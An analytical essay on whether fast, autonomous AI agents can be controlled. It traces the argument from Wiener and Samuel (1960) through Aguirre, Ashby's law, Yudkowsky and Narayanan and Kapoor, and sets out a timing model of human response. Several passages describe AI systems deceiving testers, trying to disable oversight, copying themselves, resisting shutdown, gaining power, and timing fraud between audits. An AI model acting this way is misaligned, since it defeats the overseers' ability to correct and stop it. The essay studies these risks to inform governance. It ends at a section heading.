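# Whether fast, autonomous AI agents can be controlled as other technologies are

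## The claim, its premises and its origin in 1960

Governments and companies mostly treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a powerful technology that can be controlled by the usual methods: tests before release, technical limits, inspections, and liability for harm. Some writers on AI safety expect these methods to fail for the more advanced systems that developers are trying to build. They argue that such a system would act on its own to pursue goals and would think many times faster than people, so nobody could control it once it was running. Their opponents answer that people already run many machines too fast for anyone to follow, and that a similar mix of engineering and law can control AI. The core of the argument dates from 1960, when a checkers program was among the most impressive learning programs.

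Set out as premises and a conclusion, the claim runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI acts as an agent: it chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without a person specifying each one.
2. It thinks many times faster than people do.
3. Control takes human time, because people have to notice what a system is doing, decide what to do about it, and then do it.
4. No earlier technology combined agency with such speed of thought.
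5. Therefore people could not control advanced AI once they had deployed it, and their record with earlier technologies gives no reason to expect otherwise.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has brought the claim to a wide audience, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre has given one of the more detailed accounts of what control would require.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, AI agents are hard to control whether or not some older machine had both properties. Premise 4 is included to counter the objection that people have always learned to manage dangerous inventions.

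The argument also depends on two premises that it leaves out. The first is that fast thinking leads to fast harm, though a plan may have to wait for a delivery, an official approval or a chemical reaction. The second is that a system nobody can control would do something people would want to stop. Critics tend to question the first premise, while defenders tend to focus on the second, arguing that developers cannot yet ensure what goals an advanced system would pursue.

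### Agents, tools, control and oversight

A tool is a device whose effects depend on a person deciding each use. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person specifying each step. The same AI program can be used as either. Someone who asks it what an error message means, then repairs the software by hand, is using it as a tool. If they instead ask it to repair the fault and let it choose which files to read, what to change and which tests to run, it is acting as an agent. The difference is a matter of degree. Calling a program an agent here does not imply that it is conscious or has free will.

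Control is the ability of people to understand, direct, limit, override and stop a system in time to make a difference. A person who can switch off a machine only an hour after it has done its damage has some power over it, but not control. Oversight is reviewing what a system does or has done and correcting it, and the correction may come after the fact.

Regulators and researchers often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) tried to distinguish them after reviewing how management scholars, engineers and AI researchers use them. They reserve "control" for operational measures taken before or during a system's operation to prevent a failure. "Oversight" covers later review, policy and governance, through which people find and repair failures and give firms reasons to avoid the next one. Some oversight happens in real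 time, with a supervisor who watches and steps in. But stepping in is an act of control, so oversight can prevent a failure only if a means of control is available. Oversight is enough when a bank catches a fraudulent payment late and can reverse it at little cost, but not when the harm is irreversible, as in an explosion.

Their paper also gives an example that bears on premise 3. The low-level control of a car's fuel injection works too fast for any human to supervise, so engineers work out the permissible limits beforehand and build them in. This control still takes human time, but people spend that time before the engine starts. Such built-in limits are safeguards, meaning devices or rules that limit or stop a system whether or not a person acts at that moment. Premise 3 is therefore true without qualification only of control that needs a person to step in while the system runs.

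However, the method requires engineers to know the system and the situations it will meet. Manheim and Homewood think designing such limits becomes impossible when the context shifts or nothing confines the system's range of action, at least until researchers find better ways to model the world in which the system acts. A general-purpose agent is useful because it can do different things in different places, unlike a fuel injector, which does one thing in one place.

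Alignment is the degree to which a system's goals match what people want of it. Alignment and control can partly substitute for each other. People have less need for the power to stop a well-aligned system, and they can tolerate some misalignment in a system they can reliably stop.

### Wiener's argument about time

The argument about speed goes back to Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a four-page article in the journal *Science* that grew out of a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He began by rejecting the popular assumption that nothing could come out of a machine unless someone had put it in. He also rejected the inference people drew from it, that they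 could interfere with a machine's operation or change its course whenever they liked. He thought machines could exceed some of their designers' limits, which made them both effective and possibly dangerous.

Wiener then argued that even if people can eventually understand any machine, nothing guarantees that they will do so as quickly as it works, or even within a given number of years. Machines already did certain narrow jobs far faster than people, so people might not understand how a machine had done a task until long after it had finished, when criticism was no longer useful. To prevent a disaster, people's understanding would have to keep pace with the machine's performance. He gave the example of a driver whose eyes and brakes work, but whose car could still hit a wall before the driver reacts to seeing it.

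Wiener cited checkers, where IBM had a strong program, as evidence that the gap was real. A simple game-playing program of the period gave numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and chose the move with the highest total. A learning program also stopped playing from time to time to review its past games and work out which weights would have best fitted the games it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat the person who had written it, and so had escaped its maker's "completely effective control".

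That is a strong phrase for a board game, since the programmer could still switch the machine off. But he could no longer foresee its play, because he knew the rule for changing the weights but not which weights it would produce or what moves would follow. Wiener thought this problem was general. In his view, when machines work out their own methods, their designers and operators lose a working grasp of many intermediate steps and what those steps are for. A person would need to follow those steps to see an unwanted result coming in time to prevent it.

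The article's discussion of the off switch bears most directly on present debates. People depend on feedback when they act, observing the effect and adjusting. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles and motor nerves may be sound but the patient falls over because the body sends no reliable information about its own position. Similarly, an operator with a working switch but no timely information does not know when to press it. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master comes home. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

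Wiener's other example is more instructive. A program runs a bottle factory to maximise output, and the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsellable bottles because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Nothing in the factory is fast by a computer's standards, the program need not learn anything, and the owner could have shut the factory down on any day of those six months. He fails because the bottles pile up faster than he finds out that they won't sell. The danger therefore depends on how fast the machine acts relative to how fast people find things out. Wiener said that trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster.

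Wiener therefore advised that if people are going to use a machine whose action is too fast and too irrevocable for them to interfere, they had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it". In present terms, he was saying that where control fails, safety depends on alignment. His example was a machine trained for nuclear war. Since nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, it would have to learn from war games, and if those games were badly scored, it might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points.

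Wiener's argument about time does not require superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. He wrote that machines no more intelligent than people may still outdo them at particular tasks, and he expected the human brain to stay ahead at some level of reasoning for a long time. He also argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, so ever more capable machines would bring closer the machine takeover that the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had predicted. This second argument, about obedience, is much more speculative, and the argument about time does not depend on it.

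### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist who had written the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that has not gone in, barring the occasional malfunction. The fuller wording in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* includes the phrase "Wiener, to the contrary." Samuel argued that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, either specified in advance or derived from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer also specified. In his view, anyone who believed otherwise had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion too.

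Samuel was one of Wiener's firmest critics, but he accepted premise 2, about speed. Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported his explanation of why the program by then beat him regularly. Samuel said it had a perfect memory, great accuracy and "prodigious speed", and did in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years, though it used no information or technique beyond human reach. Samuel (1981), in comments he sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession", but also said the computer was a million times as fast as the brain, a larger figure than Wiener ever gave.

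If Samuel was right that machines have no will, that rules out Butler's takeover and any version of premise 1 that gives the machine desires of its own. Most of the argument about time still holds. The car in Wiener's example has no will, and neither does the bottle factory, whose aim is exactly the one its owner gave it. The argument requires only that a machine do something its user would want to stop, and finish before the user finds out.

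Samuel even concedes how this might happen when he allows for derived intentions, since a machine that works out intermediate aims by rule can arrive at aims that the rule's writer did not expect. His own checkers program shows that supplying a rule is different from foreseeing its results. According to the abstract of his checkers paper, the program started with an incomplete list of factors thought to matter in the game, without being told how much each factor counted or whether it counted for or against a player. Within 8 or 10 hours of machine play, it could learn to play better than Samuel. Its play came, in a sense, entirely from what he had put in, but he still could not have predicted the moves.

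Samuel had a better reply, which appears in Burck's article. To instruct a machine to do something, people must first understand how to do it, so their power over machines will grow along with their understanding. If so, Wiener's gap would never open, because people would always understand a task before a machine could perform it. Samuel allowed one apparent exception. People might someday build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. Some researchers were already experimenting with networks that adjusted their own connections, such as the Perceptron, a device that learned to recognise letters and numbers. But Samuel thought a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

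This part of Samuel's reply has not held up. Nobody has copied the brain, but today's leading AI systems are self-adjusting networks. Their developers train them on large amounts of data instead of writing out the rules they follow, and understand those rules only in part. Samuel thought this understanding had to come first, but it turned out not to be necessary. That doesn't show that such systems have goals of their own, and some people still defend his scepticism on that question.

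Samuel and Wiener agreed more about blame than their tone suggests. Samuel (1962) held in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI was no threat to man, and nearly twenty years later he was still complaining that people who followed Wiener blamed the computer for human failings. Wiener also blamed people. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said the danger of machines getting the upper hand was essentially one of "intellectual laziness". The two men disagreed about whether people would have time to correct their mistakes.

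Others were already asking the same question about weapons. Burck reported a warning from David Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler that military computers would react so fast that the people nominally making the judgments would have no time to make them. Burck thought the point valid but was not much alarmed, because military and computer experts were working on the problems that speed raised. Many who now expect AI to be governable reason the same way, treating a foreseeable timing problem as one for engineers to solve.

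### The timing condition

Wiener wrote no formula, but his argument turns into one without much trouble. The inequality below is a restatement of it and does not come from his article. People can prevent a harm by stepping in only if

*time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm becomes irreversible.*

This is the timing condition. For an AI agent carrying out a harmful plan, the right-hand side depends on three quantities. One is the amount of work in the plan, in hours that a skilled person would need. Another is the speed ratio: the time a skilled person needs for a piece of work divided by the time the AI needs for the same work. The last is the time the plan spends waiting on bottlenecks, meaning steps such as experiments, deliveries or official approvals that faster thinking does not shorten. If the agent cannot get on with the work while it waits, then

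*time until irreversible harm = (hours of work ÷ speed ratio) + hours of waiting.*

Suppose the people in charge of a system need two hours to notice that something is wrong, one hour to decide what to do and half an hour to do it, for a total of 3.5 hours. Suppose also that the harmful plan contains 100 hours of human-equivalent work. At a speed ratio of 10, the agent needs 10 hours, and people can stop it with 6.5 hours to spare. At a ratio of 50, it needs 2 hours, so the harm is complete at about the time somebody first notices. If the plan also includes 24 hours of waiting on the outside world, the agent needs 26 hours at the same ratio of 50, and people can once again stop it in time.

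With no waiting, the agent finishes before people can respond if its speed ratio is above about 29, which is 100 divided by 3.5. Halving the response time to 1.75 hours would raise that threshold to about 57, so people could stop the agent that works at a ratio of 50. In this simple model, doubling the speed of the human response helps as much as halving the speed of the AI. When the plan includes the 24-hour wait, no speed ratio is high enough to beat a 3.5-hour response, because even an infinitely fast agent would have to wait the full 24 hours.

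These results depend on assumptions that real cases may not meet. They count the time people take to notice a problem from the start of the plan. If the agent working at a ratio of 10 gives no visible sign of trouble until the ninth hour, people finish responding half an hour too late, as in Wiener's example of the patient with ataxia. A wait helps only if it comes before the point of no return and people have something to see in the meantime. A single speed ratio also fails to distinguish serial speed, which is how fast one line of thought advances when each step depends on the one before, from throughput, which is how much work many copies of a system finish in a given time. A hundred copies can divide up a plan that splits into independent parts, but not a chain of steps in which each needs the result of the last.

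Meeting the condition does not guarantee success either, because people who notice in time may still choose the wrong response or have no means of stopping the system. The condition applies only where prevention depends on somebody stepping in. The limits on a fuel injector work without anyone noticing a problem, and people have much longer to respond to a harm they can easily undo, such as the bank's fraudulent payment.

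People can run short of time to control a machine even if it does not think. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004), a historian's account of the setting in which Wiener wrote, describes how this happened when long-range missiles began to replace bombers. A president who had sent out bombers had two or three hours before they reached the point of no return. With missiles, he had a few minutes to decide and could not call them back once he had fired them. Premise 4 therefore cannot rest on speed of action alone, since people have lived with weapons that left too little time for deliberation since around the time of Wiener's article. If advanced AI is new in kind, it must be because it not only acts fast but also chooses its own next step.

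Much of the present dispute is about the sizes of these quantities. People who expect control to fail assume a high speed ratio, late warning and few unavoidable waits. People who expect AI to be governable think that plans to do serious physical harm involve long waits, that automatic monitoring can help people notice problems sooner, and that safeguards can act when no person does. Wiener and Samuel could not measure these quantities for a general-purpose agent because none existed. Researchers can now time real agents and study a growing number of incidents in which people noticed a problem too late or only just in time.

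## The case that a much faster agent could not be controlled

Wiener's machines each did one job, and he worried that their operators would find out too late what the machines were doing. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, has the same worry about AI that could do almost any job and work for long periods without consulting anyone. He is also executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he urged governments to stop companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Control Inversion*, published later that year, he recommended no policies and addressed only whether people could control such systems once they became superintelligent. He concluded that on the present course people could not. He left open one narrow route to control,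 in which developers would prove mathematically how a system behaves and extend its abilities gradually.

Aguirre counts a system as under meaningful human control only if it has five properties:

1. Comprehensibility: people can understand what the system is doing and why.
2. Goal modification: they can change what it is trying to achieve.
3. Behavioural boundaries: they can set limits on what it may do.
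4. Decision override: they can block or reverse a particular decision.
5. Emergency shutdown: they can turn it off.

All of these differ from alignment. In Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast interview, Aguirre pointed out that parents usually want what is good for their children, but the children do not control them. Employees, by contrast, may disagree with their chief executive about almost everything and still do as they are told.

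### The slow executive

The main analogy in *Control Inversion* is a human chief executive whose company runs fifty times faster than she does. During her eight-hour day, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten 40-hour weeks. If the staff work around the clock, as software can, they do another twenty such weeks of work before she returns the next morning. When she takes five minutes to answer a question, the person who asked it waits more than four hours. A 3.5-hour response, as in the earlier example, would give the company 175 hours to finish whatever it had started.

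Aguirre has also used other ratios. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, the company runs 100 times faster than its head, and in the podcast it runs 1,000 times faster. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is his term for AI that matches or exceeds people in autonomy, generality and intelligence together. The ratios are illustrations, not measurements, but even a ratio of 50 is enough to cause trouble.

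Comprehensibility fails first, because it takes more of the executive's time than anything else on the list. Suppose each employee writes one page of notes per hour of work, and she reads a page in two minutes. She can read 240 pages in a day, but a single employee writes 400 in that time. With a hundred employees, she can read 0.6 per cent of what they write, even if she does nothing else. She has to rely on summaries, and the employees she is checking decide what goes into them.

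She loses decision override next, since she cannot block a decision she has not heard of, and by the time she hears of it the staff may have built months of work on it. She can still announce a new goal, but she will have trouble telling whether the company has really adopted it. Boundaries last longer because she can set them before the work starts, but they cover only situations she has thought of. Shutdown requires the least information, because she only has to know that something is badly wrong. If the staff are obedient, she keeps this power after she has mostly lost the others.

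The executive could regain much of her control by making the company wait for her decisions. As Aguirre said in the podcast, a system that has to keep returning for feedback runs at the speed of the person giving it. But waiting slows the company down. Suppose a project needs 100 hours of work, which the staff can finish while two hours pass for the executive. If ten decisions each need an hour of her attention, the project takes 12 hours, and the company is about eight times as fast as an ordinary one instead of 50 times. With two such decisions, it takes four hours, and the company is 25 times as fast. A rival that asks its executive less often will finish sooner.

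Aguirre therefore expects competition to reduce human approval to little more than clicking "yes, go ahead". Jack Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, described the same thing happening inside the slow executive's company in his newsletter, *Import AI 435*. Well-meaning staff find ways to bypass her so that they can keep working while she sleeps. Clark found the analogy "quite persuasive". It is persuasive about the incentive to bypass human approval, but the strength of that incentive depends on how many decisions need a person, and a firm can reduce that number by giving its agents routine work within fixed limits.

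### An unwilling agent and a willing one

Aguirre makes two arguments from the gap in speed, and they support different conclusions.

In one of them, the agent does not want to be controlled. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computers and influence, and impossible to reach after somebody has turned the system off. Aguirre infers that a competent agent would try to gain resources and avoid shutdown whatever its goal, for instance by lying or copying itself. People who tried to control it would then be competing against it. While they held a one-hour meeting about containing it, an agent at a ratio of 50 would have the equivalent of 50 hours to prepare. *Control Inversion*, in a passage that Clark quotes, calls this "a losing proposition regardless of initial constraints".

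The last four words overstate the case. Extra thinking time helps an agent only if it has useful actions to choose from, and those depend largely on its initial constraints. A very fast thinker on a computer with no network connection, no tools and no one to talk to may have no way to use the extra time. Aguirre concedes, in a note to *Keep the Future Human*, that a rogue AI could be a relatively minor risk if people could still shut it down. The better version of his argument is that nobody wants to buy an agent this restricted. Customers want agents that can use the internet, spend money and deal with people, and each of those permissions gives a hostile agent a way to use its extra thinking time.

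This argument also requires the agent to have goals that conflict with its supervisors'. As evidence, Aguirre cites evaluations in which AI systems deceived their testers, tried to disable oversight or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. The testers set up circumstances likely to bring out such behaviour, so the results show that it can happen but are much weaker evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

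In Aguirre's other argument, the agent is willing to cooperate. He asked his podcast interviewer to imagine an Aguirre who ran a thousand times faster than other people and wanted to be a good employee. Someone tells this faster Aguirre to invent a new fusion reactor. He wants to know whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100, but a five-minute wait for a reply would feel to him like about three and a half days. He will have thousands of such questions, and he will probably answer most of them himself, because otherwise he would hardly get any work done.

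When he does report back, he has to compress months of work into something his employer can read. Even an honest summary leaves out most of the options he rejected and the assumptions he made. She can reject his advice, but the summary gives her little basis for doing so, and if his advice keeps turning out well, she will have less and less reason to question it.

The argument about a willing agent needs fewer assumptions because the agent doesn't have to be hostile or deceitful. But it also proves less, since it shows that the employer loses control without showing that she is harmed. The fusion reactor may be exactly what she would have chosen. Aguirre accepts this. He thinks superintelligence will be beyond control, so people will probably need alignment to survive. Wiener gave similar advice in 1960 about machines too fast to interrupt.

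If speed were the only difference, the slow executive could, given enough years, read every page and understand what her staff had done, though too late to change it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a gap that extra time would not close. He assumed that a superintelligent AI would follow human instructions and asked whether people would know what to tell it. To illustrate the difficulty, he imagined humans who serve ants and try to do what the ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts.

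None of the arrangements he tried worked well. Humans who get their satisfaction from killing anteaters set up farms to breed more of them to kill. Humans limited to actions that ants can recognise can lead infected ants away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. In another version, a council of humans debates what the ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to send some of them off at close to the speed of light. The ants lose most of the benefit if they restrict their servants to what ants understand, but if they allow more, they cannot tell whether the results are what they wanted.

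Conitzer's dilemma applies most strongly when the AI is as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. He suspects that many researchers who hope to align superintelligence are picturing a less advanced AI. The slow executive is the better comparison for a system that is much faster than people but works with ideas they can follow.

### Ashby's law and the fern

Aguirre also cites the law of requisite variety as a more formal reason to doubt that people could control superintelligence. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby explained the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) with a game for two players. The disturber picks a row of a table, and the regulator sees that row and then picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column meet, and the regulator wants it to be *a*.

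| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

With this table the regulator always wins, by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Now suppose the disturber has nine rows to choose from while the regulator still has three columns, and no letter appears twice in the same column. The regulator may be able to get the same letter from three different rows by using a different column each time. For the fourth row it has to reuse a column, and that produces a new letter. Across all nine rows it cannot reduce the outcomes to fewer than 9 ÷ 3 = 3. In general, with *r* rows and *c* columns there must be at least *r ÷ c* different outcomes. Ashby used the word "variety" for the number of distinct possibilities. If variety is measured on a logarithmic scale, the division becomes a subtraction:

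*variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of the regulator's moves.*

In Aguirre's rough paraphrase, a control system needs as many knobs and dials as the system it controls has degrees of freedom. He compares a person trying to control a superintelligence to a fern trying to control General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws included the rule "do what the fern wants", the two differ so much in speed and range of action that the word "control" would not apply. He adds that the rule might not last long.

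A thermostat is a good test of whether Ashby's law rules out control by something simple. It can only turn the heat on or off, yet it handles cold winds, open doors and a room full of guests. This doesn't break the law, for three reasons.

One is that it doesn't have to hold a single exact temperature. Ashby defined success as keeping the outcome within an acceptable set, and a wide set is easier to hit. Another is that many disturbances have the same effect. A cold wind and an open door both cool the room, and the same response corrects both. Ashby extended the theorem to cover this case. If each outcome appears *k* times in every column, the minimum number of outcomes falls to *r ÷ (k × c)*, so with nine rows, three columns and *k* equal to 3, a single outcome is possible again. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the Principia Cybernetica project's website, calls this effect buffering.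 It adds that the regulator needs to match the full variety of the disturbances only to block them completely. With less variety it regulates imperfectly, which is often good enough.

The thermostat also gets many turns. If it chooses between on and off once a minute, it has 2⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves in an hour. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts how often a controller can intervene as part of requisite variety. Speed matters because a faster agent does more work between interventions. If a supervisor makes one decision an hour, an agent at human speed does one hour of work per decision, while an agent at a ratio of 50 does 50 hours' worth.

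So the law forbids neither coarse control nor an off switch. Ashby proved the basic theorem only for tables with no repeated outcomes in a column, because repeats can make the regulator's game too easy to be interesting. A reliable off switch falls outside that condition because its column has the same entry in every row, meaning that the agent stops whatever it is doing. Ashby's game also guarantees that the regulator sees the disturber's move and can answer it before the outcome is settled. The slow executive cannot count on that, so the theorem doesn't address her main problem, which is responding too late.

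The thermostat is still a poor model of a person supervising an unwilling agent, because a room does not try to evade control. An agent that wanted to escape notice might look for harmful actions that its supervisors could not tell apart from harmless ones, and then the buffering that makes a room's temperature easy to control would disappear. Coarse control is more promising for an agent that is not looking for such actions.

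Aguirre writes that the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact", though he grants that researchers have not checked the formal results as thoroughly as those of pure mathematics. Ashby's law cannot support so strong a claim. Ashby stressed that his theorem is about possible arrangements of entries in a table and does not depend on experiment. It would take evidence about the world to show that people and a superintelligence would face a table in which people lose. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, made a similar complaint about applying the law to companies and nations, which he called "more art than science".

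The fern is weak evidence for the same reason. It cannot observe General Motors or plan for it, and it had no part in founding the company. People can observe an AI system, plan for it and build it, and they choose its training, its permissions and the computers it runs on before it runs. Aguirre puts the comparison to better use in a note about AI companies' plan to have each generation of AI help align the next. A first-grader charmed by a fern looks after it and writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each handover might seem to go well, but the instructions would hardly affect what the company does for the fern, which depends almost entirely on how much its managers and shareholders happen to care about ferns. This is a fair warning about long chains of delegation, although developers can test an AI system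 at each step, while the fern cannot test the people in its chain.

### Why there may be no second attempt

People usually learn to control a dangerous technology by making mistakes with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argues that superintelligence may not allow this, because the first serious failure could leave nobody able to correct it. He compares it to a space probe, which engineers cannot reach to repair after launch. In 1982 engineers sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to help it manage its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which cut the link they needed to correct the mistake, and they never regained contact.

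Yudkowsky also worries that whatever makes a test safe makes it different from real use. NASA lost the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was propellant vapour that had leaked and built up during eleven months in space, conditions that tests on the ground had not reproduced. With AI, developers can experiment only on systems too weak to defeat them. A system that could defeat them would be in a new situation, and might recognise that it was. Good behaviour in the earlier tests would therefore not show that it was safe.

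A common answer is that developers will learn a great deal from weaker systems. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects experiments and trial and error to provide a lot of useful feedback. Others add that AI systems will probably try to deceive people before they are good at it, and so give themselves away. Yudkowsky doubts that people will learn enough from weaker systems. The two sides disagree about how well lessons from weak systems will apply to strong ones, which neither can yet quantify.

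Some critics think "only one attempt" is the wrong description. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, people may have time for one mission to deflect it, or two, or none, depending on how quickly they can work compared with how much time they have. One critic restated the problem in terms of control theory, saying that a system fails if it drifts off course faster than its controller can correct it. This is the timing condition again, and it suggests that the number of attempts depends on the speed ratio, the warning time and the bottlenecks, and is not a fixed property of superintelligence.

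Others point out that both sides in a war may get only one attempt, and one of them still wins. An AI trying to seize power would also be making its first attempt, against opponents it had never fought. But even if people stopped one such system, they might let someone build another and face the same risk again.

The most useful objection is that the argument for a single attempt depends on how the AI fails. An AI that cheats on its tasks, or clumsily pursues a garbled version of its goal, can do a lot of damage and still leave people able to fix it. The argument is much stronger if the AI is secretly working to gain power and waits until it can succeed, so it relies heavily on the assumption behind Aguirre's argument about an unwilling agent. If that assumption is right, success with one system would not guarantee success with the next. If developers built a hundred such systems, each with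 an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent.

The claim that nobody could control an AI "once deployed" also needs qualifying, because deployment is often reversible. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it. If the company instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall the copies, and *Keep the Future Human* notes that users can train the safeguards out of them. An agent that copied itself to other computers without permission would create the same problem. Aguirre describes a third possibility, in which people depend on AI so heavily that they can't turn it off, just as they couldn't turn off oil companies or the internet. That dependence could take years to develop, so people would have plenty of time to notice it, but it would be hard to get them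 to act.

### Whether people already control things they cannot follow

The main objection to Aguirre's case is that hardly anyone fully understands the organisations they are in charge of. Shareholders own companies whose work they could not do. Company boards meet a few times a year, and voters choose governments that make thousands of decisions they never hear about. If control required people to follow everything, shareholders, boards and voters would have no control.

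The slow executive who approves summaries may be doing a normal chief executive's job. According to Ribbonfarm's *CEOs Don't Steer* (2017), chief executives rarely plan and carry out a company's changes of course. They back decisions that other people propose and execute, sometimes including ones they don't believe in, as a hedge against being wrong. The blogger apenwarr similarly writes that executives in large firms ratify their subordinates' decisions after checking them against the organisation's values. They send back decisions that don't fit and fire people who ignore the values. Both sources are opinion pieces, not studies of how executives spend their time.

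Chin and colleagues define control in a way that fits this picture, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this standard, governments and schoolteachers can be in control without physically steering the people they are responsible for. Control also comes at different levels, so someone can lose control of details but keep control of what matters most. An executive who could not explain one decision in a hundred would still be in control if the company kept reaching the goals she set and changed course when she changed them.

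Their definition is less strict than Aguirre's five properties, but time is still a problem for her under it. They also require a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and they list late indicators and insufficient reaction time among the ways control can fail.

Aguirre has already accepted part of the objection. He grants that the head of an ordinary large company can understand the big picture with the right people around her, even though she cannot track everything, and that very clever people are more or less manageable. His analogy changes only the speed of everyone else in the company. This suggests the reply that organisations are controllable because they consist of people, who think at human speed and whom others can punish or replace.

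The part about speed is convincing. A firm with 10,000 employees does far more work in an hour than one agent running at 50 times human speed, but the firm still plans at human speed, because its plans have to pass through meetings and messages between people who need time to read and think. A scheme to deceive the board may take weeks to organise, and anyone asked to join may refuse or tell a journalist. The firm's auditors also think as fast as the people they audit.

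People could try to restore that balance by using AI systems as auditors. Aguirre objects that AI could help to contain other AI only if people gave it enormous authority, which would itself be a loss of control. But owners already give accountants considerable authority without losing control of their companies. A bigger worry is that the auditors might share the faults of the systems they check. Employees differ in their motives, but copies of one model may all have the same blind spot or the same reason not to report a problem. Using auditors built by a different developer would reduce this risk but might not remove it.

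The part about punishment and replacement is less convincing. A developer can retrain or replace an AI system far more easily than a board can replace its workforce, and can first test it in thousands of staged situations. Punishment deters people because they care about their money, freedom and reputation, but nobody knows whether an AI system would respond to a threat in the same way. Replacement works only if somebody has discovered a reason for it, so it still depends on some understanding of the system.

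Organisations are also not a very reassuring model. Aguirre points to corporations that gained political power in order to weaken regulation, kept secrets to avoid outside control and undermined research showing the harm they did. Their owners and governments often took years to respond, which was possible because the harm usually built up slowly too. Suppose a fraud takes 2,000 hours of skilled work, about a year for one employee. Auditors who check every quarter have several chances to catch the employee before the fraud is complete. An agent working 50 times as fast would need 40 hours, so it could start after one audit and finish long before the next. To have as many chances of catching it, the auditors would have to check about every ten hours.

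## The case that AI can be governed like other powerful technologies

People overseeing a fast AI agent could end up like a slow executive whose staff can sign contracts and spend money before she has heard what they are planning. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people can avoid this by deciding in advance what an AI system may do, and by giving it more freedom only as it proves reliable. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

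### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect it to have profound effects too. They use "normal" to describe current AI, to predict what AI will be like in the foreseeable future, and to argue that people should treat it as a tool they can and should keep under control. They object to treating AI as a separate species that will determine its own future. They think keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

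The forecast that humans will keep control of AI depends partly on people following the recommendations that accompany it. It could fail if companies gave AI systems unchecked authority over power grids and payments. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) accepts that human choices could lead to radically different futures, including the one its opponents fear. The argument is that people have good ways to keep control and strong reasons to use them, which is a weaker claim than saying that AI could never escape control.

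They also limit the prediction's scope. They describe what they see as the median outcome, without giving probabilities, and leave out military AI because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. They don't try to predict beyond a world in which AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025. They say someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. They expect new technology to spread slowly through the economy even when its abilities grow quickly, so they think neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view.

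### Capability and power

Writers on superintelligence often rank species on a single scale of intelligence and put future AI far above people. Narayanan and Kapoor think the scale is poorly defined and that the important quantity is power, the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little in body or brain from their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate, because they have better knowledge and tools and can organise themselves on a large scale.

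A system's capability is what it can do, while its power also depends on what people and other systems let it do. A payroll program might be able to write a perfect order to transfer $10 million, but it can move the money only if a bank accepts its orders. This distinction separates two steps on the path to a loss of control. AI gains power as it becomes more capable, and then it uses that power against people's interests.

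Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, hoping the system will use its power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining that much power.

An agent that plans quickly still needs access to carry out its plans, so fast thinking doesn't necessarily lead to fast harm. But an agent that is good enough at finding security flaws or persuading people may gain access that nobody meant to give it.

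### People who also have AI

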